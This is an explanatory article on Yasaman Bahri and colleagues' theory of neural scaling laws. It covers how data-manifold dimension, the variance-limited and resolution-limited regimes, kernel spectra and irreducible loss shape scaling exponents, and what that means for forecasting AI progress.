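# What Yasaman Bahri's theory of scaling implies for predicting AI progress

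## What does the theory say sets the steepness of a scaling law?

Neural scaling laws are empirical rules that relate a neural network's performance to the resources used to build it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training tunes them until the function fits a set of examples. Across many kinds of network and data, the error falls smoothly as the number of parameters or examples grows, and the curve is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope of that line is easy to measure but harder to explain. Why the error takes this form and what determines the slope are still open questions in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

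Yasaman Bahri, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, helped write one of the best-known answers. She trained in quantum condensed matter theory and has a physics PhD from the University of California, Berkeley. Much of her work on neural networks concerns limiting cases, such as networks with infinitely many units in each layer. "Often you start by taking the limits and perturbing from there," she said in the Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* The theory of scaling takes the same approach.

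The theory comes from *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer, Jared Kaplan, Jaehoon Lee and Utkarsh Sharma, who contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. The paper contains two theorems, an argument about very wide networks and a calculation for linear models. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version under the same title in 2024. Its abstract keeps the same classification and explanations, but also includes the point that different mechanisms can drive improvements in loss, which the 2021 abstract leaves implicit. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Bahri wrote that the field lacked a full understanding of what governs scaling.

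### Loss, power laws and exponents

The quantity that falls is the loss, a number that measures a model's prediction error on data outside its training set. Lower is better. Some of the loss can never go away, because the data are partly unpredictable: no model could always guess the next word of a novel. That remainder is the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, and it often follows a power law:

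L = k / x^α

In this formula, L is the reducible loss, k is a constant, and x is a resource, either the number of parameters P or the number of training examples D. The scaling exponent α sets the steepness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same definition and treats the law as a local empirical model because slopes differ between experimental regimes.

Halving L requires doubling x^α, so the resource has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). That is 2 times the resource if α is 1, 4 times if α is 0.5, and 1,024 times if α is 0.1. Real exponents are often small. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) puts them at around 0.1 across a wide variety of architectures, tasks and datasets. For growth in parameters, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) cites about 0.5 for image classification and about 0.076 for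 language modeling. At 0.076, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 9,100 times the parameters.

The exponent α therefore matters more than the constant k over a large enough increase in scale. A training method that halves k halves the loss at every scale, but one that raises α reduces the loss by a factor that grows with scale.

### Four regimes

If a developer increases only one of the two resources, the effect on the loss depends on which one it is and whether the other is scarce or plentiful. The 2021 version treats each of the four resulting cases.

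| Growing resource | Variance-limited: the other resource is fixed and scarce | Resolution-limited: the other resource is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Data (D) | D is far above P; the gap to a floor shrinks as 1/D | P is far above D; the loss falls as 1/D^α_D, and α_D depends on the data |
| Parameters (P) | Width is far above D; the gap to a floor shrinks as 1/width | D is far above P; the loss falls as 1/P^α_P, and α_P depends on the data |

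The top left cell describes a tiny network trained on an ever larger dataset. The network soon captures nearly everything its size allows, and its loss then approaches a floor set by that size. This floor usually lies above the irreducible loss, because a bigger network could do better. In the top right cell, the network has spare capacity and still learns more about the shape of the data from every new example.

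### Where the exponent is 1

The variance-limited result comes from the statistics of sampling. A training set is a random sample of all possible data. For any given setting of the parameters, the average error on the sample differs from the true average by a random amount whose variance is of order 1/D, much as in an opinion poll. This difference carries over into the gradient, which determines the direction in which training adjusts each parameter.

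Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, spelled out the next step in a 2021 summary for the Alignment Newsletter. Call the error in the gradient δ and expand the final loss in powers of it:

loss = infinite-data loss + A·δ + B·δ² + …

Averaging over many possible training sets removes the term with A, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The term with B remains because δ² is never negative, and the average of δ² is the variance, which is of order 1/D. So the gap between the loss and its infinite-data value shrinks as 1/D, and the exponent is 1.

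The argument requires only a smooth limit as the dataset grows, whatever the data contains, which is why physicists would call the exponent universal. Bahri and colleagues make this argument for training in which every step uses the whole dataset. They expect the result to hold when each step uses a small batch of examples, as is normal in practice, but they do not prove it.

The loss depends on width in a similar way. The width of a network is the number of units in each layer, and as it grows, the network's predictions approach those of a much simpler linear model. The deviations from that model have a variance of order 1/width, so the gap between the loss and its infinite-width value also shrinks as 1/width. Most of a deep network's parameters are weights connecting neighboring layers, so the total number of parameters, P, grows roughly as the square of the width. The gap therefore shrinks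 as 1/√P, and halving it takes twice the width, or four times the parameters. For linear models, the gap shrinks as 1/P.

The width result is less universal than the data result. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon et al., 2024) describes networks that approach their infinite-width behavior at the rate 1/width early in training. Late in training, the rate becomes a different power of the width, with an exponent that depends on the architecture and the task.

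An exponent of 1 is steeper than one of 0.1, but it describes how loss approaches a floor set by the scarce resource. Developers who can increase both resources have little reason to stay in that regime. Bahri and colleagues regard the resolution-limited regime as closer to how people train real networks, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls it the more accurate picture for forecasting capabilities.

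### Where the exponent depends on dimension

A color photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels is a list of three million numbers, so it is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. Real photographs lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. Sharma and Kaplan add that the surface depends on the task as well as the data, because a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can ignore details that don't help tell them apart.

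If D training examples are scattered over this surface, each sits in a patch covering about 1/D of it. In d dimensions, a patch of that size has sides of length proportional to D^(-1/d). The typical distance from a new example to its nearest training example shrinks at the same rate. Halving that distance takes twice as many training examples on a line, four times as many on a sheet, and 2^20 (about a million) times as many in twenty dimensions.

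The first theorem in the 2021 version uses the distance between a new example and its nearest training example to bound the loss. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if, between any two inputs, its value changes by at most K times the distance between them. The theorem assumes that the true relation between inputs and outputs, F, and the trained network, f, are Lipschitz with constants K_F and K_f, and that f equals F at every training example. Between a new example and its nearest training example, f changes by at most K_f times the distance, and F by at most K_F times the distance. Since f and F agree at the training example, they differ by at most (K_f + K_F) times the distance at the new one. If the loss is also Lipschitz in the prediction, and zero when the prediction is perfect, the average loss is at most a constant times D^(-1/d).

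This is an upper bound on the loss, so the exponent is at least 1/d. The theorem assumes that K_f stays bounded as the dataset grows, so it would not cover a network that fitted every example by varying more and more sharply between them.

For parameters, the second theorem replaces the D training examples with P points at which the network reproduces the true function, and the bound becomes P^(-1/d). Bahri and colleagues justify this by imagining a smooth function that interpolates among P points picked from an unlimited training set. Such a function can be constructed, but they must also assume that training finds one at least as good.

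The bound of 1/d is loose for the losses used in practice. Sharma and Kaplan show why with a toy model that divides a d-dimensional cube into P small cubes with sides of length s and predicts one constant value inside each. In one dimension, the prediction looks like a staircase laid over a curve. Since P = s^(-d), the side length is P^(-1/d). The prediction error within a small cube is proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², and the loss falls as P^(-2/d). *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions* uses the same proof to get an exponent of 2/d for mean squared error.

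Many neural networks can fit the true function more closely than a staircase does. A common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of flat, tilted pieces. Each piece can match the slope of the true function as well as its height, so the remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to s². The loss is the square of this error, so it is proportional to s⁴ and falls as P^(-4/d).

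Sharma and Kaplan show that the same exponent holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss in language modeling, after subtracting the irreducible part, because the remaining loss is, to leading order, proportional to the square of the prediction error. The peer-reviewed version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022), also gives an exponent of 4/d.

If the pieces are polynomials of degree m and the loss is the error raised to the power p, the exponent is (m + 1)p/d. Linear pieces have m = 1 and squared error has p = 2, which gives 4/d. *Precision Machine Learning* uses root mean squared error instead, so it predicts 2/d for the same networks. Scaling exponents are comparable only if they are based on the same measure of error.

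The reasoning for data is similar. Bahri and colleagues expand the loss at a new example around the nearest training example. The first nonzero term is of order n in the distance between them, with n at least 2, so the loss scales as D^(-n/d). With an accurate piecewise-linear fit, n is generally at least 4. They prove that the exponent is at least 1/d, and they expect these larger values in the typical case.

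| Intrinsic dimension d | Exponent at 4/d | Data needed to halve the loss at 4/d | Data needed at 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 1,048,576 times |

Dimension has the largest effect in the table. Going from 20 to 40 dimensions squares the factor by which the dataset must grow, and so does using flat pieces instead of tilted ones. A measured slope does not by itself identify the regime, because the four-dimensional data in the first row give an exponent of 1, the same as in the variance-limited regime, through an unrelated mechanism.

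4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, because some targets are simpler than their dimension suggests. Suppose the data manifold has ten dimensions, and the output is the sum of two parts, one depending on six features of the input and the other on the remaining four. A network can learn the two parts separately, so the harder, six-dimensional part sets the exponent, which is 4/6 instead of 4/10. Sharma and Kaplan predicted this effect and confirmed it in experiments on artificial data.

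### The dispute over 2/d

Shah's newsletter summary contained an argument for 2/d that he later withdrew. He reasoned that a network which fits its training data perfectly has zero loss at each training example. Zero is the minimum, so the gradient of the loss there must be zero, and the loss near a training example must grow with the square of the distance.

A reader objected that training fixes the network's value at each example but not its slope. In a slightly tidied version of the reader's example, the training examples are at the whole numbers, all with the value zero, and the true function is a sine wave that crosses zero at every whole number. A network that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, but near each whole number its error grows in proportion to the distance from that number. The reader suspected that Shah had confused two gradients. Training drives the gradient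 with respect to the parameters to zero, but the expansion uses the gradient with respect to the input. Shah agreed and marked the argument as one he no longer endorsed.

He probably conceded too much, because the reader's example measures loss as the absolute difference between prediction and truth. When the distance from a whole number doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the absolute error on the sine wave also doubles, from about 0.031 to about 0.063, but the squared error quadruples, from about 0.001 to about 0.004. A later commenter on the newsletter explained that the gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is twice the error times the difference in slopes. The error is zero at a training example, so the gradient is zero there too, however much the slopes differ.

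The step to 2/d therefore holds for squared error, but for absolute error a staircase fit gives only 1/d. The 2021 version required the loss to be analytic in the difference between prediction and truth, meaning that a power series describes it, and to have its minimum where the difference is zero. This condition allows squared error but rules out absolute error, which has a sharp corner at zero.

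### The same result from a kernel spectrum

Bahri and colleagues also derive the exponent in a linear model, which is simple enough to solve. The model computes a fixed set of features from each input and learns only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks behave like this under suitable training, which connects the derivation to Bahri's earlier work on infinite width. A "teacher" model of this kind generates the answers, and a "student" model with access to some or all of the same features learns to reproduce them.

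The data vary a lot along some combinations of features and hardly at all along others. The kernel spectrum lists these amounts of variation, called eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. Suppose the spectrum follows a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue equal to i^-(1+α_K). Roughly, D examples let the student learn the D combinations with the largest eigenvalues, and the loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is proportional to D^(-α_K). If α_K = 0.5, the eigenvalues beyond the 100th add up to about 0.2 and those beyond the 400th to about 0.1, so quadrupling the data halves the loss.

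The shortcut of counting the missed eigenvalues is accurate when α_K is large. The 2021 version handles the general case with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, and obtains the same exponent.

The effect of dimension depends on how smooth the kernel is. The kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs as the features represent them. If it can be differentiated t times on a d-dimensional space, its n-th eigenvalue can be no larger than about n^-(1+t/d), a type of result that goes back to Hermann Weyl in 1912. The simplest case is a d-dimensional torus, a space that wraps around in every direction, where the features are waves. The number of waves up to a given frequency f grows as f^d. In high dimensions, a great many low-frequency waves therefore come before the high-frequency ones in the list of eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues shrink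 slowly. If the kernel is only as smooth as the bound requires, its eigenvalues shrink at the rate the bound gives, and α_K equals t/d. The dimension is again in the denominator, with the smoothness t in place of the 4.

The same law holds for parameters in this model. With unlimited data and only P features, the loss falls as P^(-α_K), so α_P, α_D and α_K are all equal. Bahri and colleagues call this relation a duality because choosing P random features and D random training examples are interchangeable in the equations.

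The equality depends on the setup. The teacher's weights are random and on average equally large for every feature, but the labels of a real dataset may be determined mostly by a few features. The setup also keeps the features fixed, while an ordinary network changes them as it trains. The 2021 version reports that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones, so a network's spectrum before training is a poor predictor of its exponent after training.

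## Does the dimension of the data predict the exponents of real models?

Testing the rule α = 4/d requires measuring the exponent α and the dimension d separately. Researchers can measure the exponent by training a series of networks. The dimension is harder to measure because nobody can inspect the surface on which photographs or sentences lie. Bahri and colleagues therefore began with artificial data, whose dimension they could choose.

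### Artificial data

The student in these experiments learned to reproduce a teacher's answers, as in the linear model, but both were neural networks. The inputs were random points in a d-dimensional cube, with d from 2 to 9, so 4/d ranged from 2 down to 0.44. The students had two hidden layers of 192 units each, twice the teacher's width, and trained on datasets of many sizes. The exponents for dataset size closely matched 4/d, as did the exponents for parameter count in separate runs.

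Sharma and Kaplan had already run the parameter version with 2 to 19 input features. They estimated d from the student's activations, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each input. Their method compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbor with its distance to the next nearest. These distances are almost equal in high dimensions but often differ a lot in low ones. The estimated d was almost exactly 4/α. They also varied the loss by raising the error to the power p. In an experiment with d of about 7, the exponent was close to the predicted 2p/d.

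The formula has no adjustable constants, so this is good evidence, but the conditions were favorable. The teacher was a smooth function without noise, and the inputs filled the cube evenly.

The variance-limited exponent of 1 was also found on real images. To test it for data, Bahri and colleagues trained tiny networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger sets of images. To test it for width, they trained networks from 64 to 11,585 units wide on only 100 examples and subtracted the loss of an infinitely wide network. The exponents were close to 1 across datasets, architectures and loss functions. Linear models that used features from a pretrained image network were an exception. After long training, their exponents differed from 1, possibly because the error spikes when D is close to P and distorts the fit.

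### Real images

The resolution-limited prediction did less well on real images. Bahri and colleagues trained convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on datasets such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They estimated d from nearest neighbors, compared it with 4/α_D, and described the relation as "less clear" than in the teacher-student experiments.

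Sharma and Kaplan's results for parameters were also mixed. Simple networks on CIFAR-10 matched 4/α = d quite well, but the power laws were less clean on three other datasets. Even the smallest CIFAR-10 networks did better on their training images than on new ones, so limited data was affecting a test meant for unlimited data. Other researchers had used stronger networks on CIFAR-10 and found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which fits the formula. But the two numbers came from different studies, and the exponent was for the share of wrong answers instead of the loss.

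Bahri and colleagues also tested whether changing the data changed the exponent. When they merged the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones, performance changed but α_D did not. When they added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10, α_D changed markedly. Both results make sense if the exponent depends on the images and not on the labels, because merging classes leaves the images unchanged, while noise moves them off the data manifold in all directions.

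The result for merged classes fits poorly with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the manifold depends on the task. On their view, a network with fewer classes to tell apart can ignore more detail, so its manifold should have fewer dimensions and its exponent should be larger. Bahri and colleagues suggest instead that networks mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the classification task.

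### The mismatch for language models

The simple rule fails for language, the case that matters most for recent AI. Sharma and Kaplan tested it on the smallest version (117 million parameters) of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They ran the model on 10,000 passages of text and recorded its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each passage. The estimated dimension was at least 90, but the rule would require a dimension of about 53 to match the known exponent for parameters, 0.076.

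A dimension of 90 implies an exponent of 0.044, compared with the measured 0.076. This small difference greatly changes the number of parameters needed to halve the loss. The increase would be about 5.9 million times instead of about 9,100 times, so the rule overstates it by a factor of about 650.

The dimension itself is also uncertain. The nearest-neighbor method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually underestimates higher ones. Activations from within a single passage of 1,024 tokens gave a dimension of only about 7, so text may not have one intrinsic dimension. The first attention layer gave 50 to 80, which includes the hoped-for 53, but Sharma and Kaplan declined to use it because early layers don't necessarily reflect what the model uses to predict the next token.

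The true mismatch is probably larger. The exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit that leaves out the irreducible loss, which makes exponents look too small. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted DeepMind's Chinchilla results with the irreducible loss included and got an exponent of about 0.35 for parameters. That would correspond to a dimension between 11 and 12.

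None of this contradicts the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher for simpler targets. Sharma and Kaplan add that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, may mix several manifolds in the same layer, which would inflate the measured dimension.

But a lower limit is a weak predictor. Only an exponent below 4/d would count against the theory, and for text that threshold is 0.044 or less. Exponents of 0.076 and 0.35 are both consistent with the theory, though they imply very different gains from scaling. At 0.35, halving the reducible loss takes only about 7 times the parameters.

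### Predicting the exponent from word statistics

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict α_D for language without using dimension. They use two properties of the text:

- **Uncertainty about the next token.** Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to guess. With n preceding tokens, the uncertainty exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(-γ).
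- **Correlation between tokens.** Tokens that are n positions apart are correlated with a strength proportional to n^(-β).

A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. With D tokens of training text, sampling noise in the correlations is of order 1/√D, so a correlation is detectable only if n^(-β) is larger than that. This limits the useful context to about D^(1/(2β)) tokens. If the model makes good use of that context, its reducible loss is the remaining uncertainty, which is the length of the useful context raised to the power -γ. Therefore:

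α_D = γ/(2β)

| Text | γ | β | Predicted α_D | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 136 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted ranges when the fits used as many as 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and all 8 on the WikiText curve. These predictions matched the measurements much better than 4/d did for GPT-2, but the predicted range for WikiText is wide. Halving the reducible loss would take about 65 times the data at one end of that range and 390 times at the other.

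The formula has no constants to adjust, but it requires a trained model. Counting word pairs is enough to measure β. There are far too many different long passages to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from how a well-trained model's loss falls as it sees more context. Several architectures gave nearly the same γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text.

The derivation also assumes that once a correlation is detectable, the model quickly learns to use it. Measurements on TinyStories supported this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods, which compute a fixed set of features. They argue that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance for language models, which develop their own features for grammar and meaning during training. This criticism applies to Bahri and colleagues' linear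 model, but not to their argument from the data manifold, which allows a network to learn its features.

So far the evidence covers only short contexts. The useful context in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, while leading models can take in more than 100,000 and train on trillions. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the formula is right, the exponent should change once there is enough data to detect those longer-range correlations.

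### Power laws from data that contain none

The linear model assumes a power law in the kernel spectrum, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume two power laws in the text data. Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the loss can follow a power law when the data contain none.

The researchers used random walks on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them linked, and a random walk moves repeatedly from one node to a linked one. They placed the links at random, so neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. The loss still fell as a power law. On a graph with about 8,000 nodes, a power law fitted the data curves with about one twenty-fourth the squared error of an exponential curve.

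| Graph | Choice of link | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 links | All equally likely | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 nodes, 50,000 links | All equally likely | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| 8,000 nodes, 50,000 links | Some likelier than others | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | All equally likely | 1.36 | 2.44 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | Some likelier than others | 0.85 | 2.17 |

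One explanation is Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited argument. Predicting the walk means learning a table of probabilities, and the simplest method is to count how often each step occurs. This estimates each probability with an error of order 1/√D. The excess loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls as 1/D even without a power law in the data.

This explains why a power law can appear, but it doesn't give the right slope. With equally likely links, the measured exponents for data are 0.68 and 0.75 on the smaller graphs and 1.36 on the largest, rather than 1. The low values may come from the training method. Each model saw its data only once, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps, and the curves mix the effects of less data and less training.

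An exponent above 1 means that the network improved faster than counting would. This may be because it learned that all links from a node are equally likely, which counting does not use. The exponent on the largest graph did drop to 0.85 when some links were more likely than others, but the same change made almost no difference on the 8,000-node graph.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial text, which ranged from simple word-pair statistics to the output of small language models, and on real text. For word pairs, the exponents were 0.98 for parameters (α_P) and 0.55 for data (α_D). For real text, they were about 0.50 and 0.41. Complexity therefore affects the two exponents differently, and α_P and α_D are not equal for word pairs as they are in the linear model.

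The theory describes a manifold that the network forms internally, and Sharma and Kaplan estimated its dimension in GPT-2. The researchers doubt that a data manifold can explain the exponents, since tokens are discrete and have no obvious surface, but their objection doesn't account for this internal manifold.

Other explanations do not need a manifold either. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a 2023 paper by Eric Michaud and colleagues, treats learning as acquiring many separate skills, and assumes that how often each is useful follows a power law. The loss is then a sum over the skills not yet learned, much like the sum of missed eigenvalues in the linear model. Another proposal attributes the power law in the loss to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

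### Can a different network change the exponent?

If the data alone set the exponent, a better architecture could lower the loss by a constant factor but could not make it fall more steeply with scale. Sharma and Kaplan predicted that architecture would affect the exponent only through the dimension of the manifold that a network learns. They cited as support a 2020 study in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, had similar exponents. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that transformers have the better exponent.

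Bahri and colleagues' experiments show that the network affects the exponent. On CIFAR-10, α_D increased with the network's width up to a certain width, then stopped changing. Varying the depth from 10 to 40 layers had only a mild effect. The theory can accommodate the effect of width, because a narrow network may not have enough parameters to be in the resolution-limited regime.

Trained features outperform fixed ones, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the data alone set the exponent. Bahri and colleagues also suggest searching for architectures with larger exponents.

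Chen and colleagues report such an improvement for language models. They start with a shallower transformer and make it deeper partway through training by copying its middle layers. They also rescale the signal between groups of layers and add back an earlier representation of the input. They argue that networks learn simple patterns first, so much of the depth is wasted early in training. Larger models are deeper and waste more, so the savings grow with scale.

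On a large collection of web text, the measured exponent for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) rose only slightly, from 0.1113 to 0.1168. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 380 times the compute instead of about 510. The compute needed to match a standard transformer fell by a factor of 1.30 at 10^18 operations and 1.55 at 10^20.

The result depends on careful tuning. When Chen and colleagues changed only the connections between layers and kept the standard transformer's training settings, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. They therefore tuned each architecture separately. They also tested their fitted curve on a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with 8 times as much compute as the largest run used in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted.

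That model matched OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 2020 on 22 tasks, with about 20 times less compute. The two models trained on different data, the GPT-3 score is an estimate, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative. Compared with a standard transformer trained on the same data with a similarly tuned recipe, the model needed 1.8 times less compute at that scale, so most of the 20-fold gap has other causes.

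These results don't refute the manifold theory, which concerns well-trained networks, not the compute needed to train them. Sharma and Kaplan noted that explaining the exponent for compute would also require a theory of optimization. But a change in the training method that steepens the curve matters to a forecaster whatever its cause. Chen and colleagues project that their saving will reach 2.7 times at 10^25 operations, which is about 8,000 times the compute of their largest run.

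## When does a power law bend or stop?

An extrapolation as long as Chen and colleagues' can go wrong even when the fit is excellent. Another resource may become the bottleneck, the fit may leave out the irreducible loss, or developers may run short of fresh data. Bahri and colleagues' theory predicts what happens when the bottleneck changes. But it takes the irreducible loss as given and assumes fresh samples from one unchanging source.

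### When the bottleneck changes

A small network might have a loss of 0.40, of which 0.30 is a floor set by its size. The remaining 0.10 shrinks as 1/D, as in the variance-limited regime, so ten times the data cuts it to 0.01 and the total loss to 0.31. A much larger network might also have a loss of 0.40, but with no floor and an α_D of 0.25. Ten times the data divides its loss by 10^0.25, or about 1.8, which leaves 0.22. The small network's loss falls only about half as much, even though its exponent is larger.

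The floor is hard to see in advance. While data are scarce, even a small network is resolution-limited, and its curve flattens only later.

Language models show the same pattern. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred training runs, in the study that produced the Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/P^α_P + B/D^α_D

Here L is the total loss and E is the irreducible part. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and refitted the formula. Epoch AI's page for the paper gives the result as L = 1.82 + 482/P^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the second and third terms are both about 0.36. The table shows what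 the formula predicts if a developer scales up from there.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 times | 2.53 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10 times | 2.33 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 100 times | 2.24 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 times | 2.13 |

The last two rows use the same compute, but the developer who scales both resources gets the lower loss. The 1-billion-parameter model's loss can never fall below 2.17, however much text it is trained on.

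The theory predicts this floor, but it predicts that the gap above it shrinks as 1/D, whereas in the formula the gap shrinks as 1/D^0.366. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI designed their 2020 formula to behave as 1/D when data are plentiful. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that Hoffmann's formula lacks theoretical support, and they got better fits by giving each model size its own curve, with its own floor and exponent.

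The 1/D rate is in some doubt. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on large sets of images and wide networks on small sets. They found exponents of about 0.5 in both cases and could not reproduce the value of 1. They suggest that different learning rates and starting weights may be responsible. They also used Adam, a more elaborate training algorithm than the plain gradient descent in Bahri and colleagues' experiments. With an exponent of 0.5, the small network in the first example would reach 0.33 instead of 0.31, with the floor still at 0.30.

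Nikolaou and colleagues also studied a bend caused by width. Beyond a certain width, their networks stopped learning features and behaved like linear models with fixed features. That width was less than a tenth of the typical width of a large language model. Since learned features scale better than fixed ones, a curve measured on narrow networks could flatten as the networks get wider. Whether it does depends on how developers set the starting weights and learning rates, and some choices preserve feature learning at any width.

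### When the fit leaves out the irreducible loss

Suppose the true loss is 1 + x^(-0.2), so the irreducible loss is 1 and the exponent is 0.2. A forecaster who doesn't know about the irreducible loss measures the loss at x = 1 and x = 1,000, then draws a straight line through the two points on logarithmic axes. The slope of that line gives an exponent of 0.068.

| x | True loss | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
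| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 27,000 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 0.78 |

The line falls below the irreducible loss at about x = 27,000 and then predicts losses that no model could reach, so its forecast of the loss is too optimistic. Its exponent of 0.068, however, is too pessimistic, because it implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 27,000 times the resource, when the true exponent of 0.2 requires 32 times. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

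This probably explains part of a well-known disagreement about language models. The essay *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* points out that Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 fit had no irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues included one in theirs.

| Fit | Irreducible loss | α_D | Data needed to halve the rest | Dimension if α_D = 4/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | None | 0.095 | about 1,500 times | 42 |
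| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.28 | 12 times | 14 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.366 | 7 times | 11 |

The second and third rows use the same experiments, so any estimate of the dimension of text from its exponent depends heavily on the fit.

The 2020 and 2022 studies also disagreed about how to use a larger compute budget. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older recommendation and traced the gap to three causes: the compute used by a network's last layer, the length of the warmup at the start of training, and optimizer settings that should have changed with scale. After they corrected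 these, their results closely matched those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Another explanation is that the two studies counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. On this view, their rule was a good approximation for small models, but the slope changed as models grew.

### Real and apparent bends

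A curve can also appear to bend while the underlying power law continues. The LessWrong post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites Hoffmann and colleagues' fit as a function of compute alone. On that curve, the loss is 2.34 at 10^21 operations, 1.91 at 10^24 and 1.77 at 10^27. The first thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.43 and the second by only 0.14, but each divides the reducible loss by about 2.9. A flattening curve for the total loss is therefore weak evidence that scaling has stopped working.

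A forecaster has to subtract the irreducible loss to tell a real bend from an apparent one, but nobody can measure that loss directly. The estimates in the table above differ by 0.13, so a model with a loss of 1.95 would have a reducible loss of 0.26 under one estimate and 0.13 under the other.

The fitting procedure also adds errors. Lilian Weng's review *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) has a section on how tricky fitting is in practice. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, built a simulation that lets readers change the noise, rounding and range of the data and see how the forecast changes.

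Her main example is Besiroglu and colleagues' check of the Chinchilla fit. Hoffmann and colleagues' software minimized the average error over all runs instead of the sum, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding the published constants also biased the formula's predictions. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but the team had probably run fewer than 500.

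*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another check, which used 115 data points recovered from one of the original figures to re-estimate the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute. The central estimate was still about 0.50, but the confidence interval was about 0.045 wide instead of 0.001. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the wider interval leaves the best model size uncertain by a factor of 1.5, compared with 1% for the narrower one.

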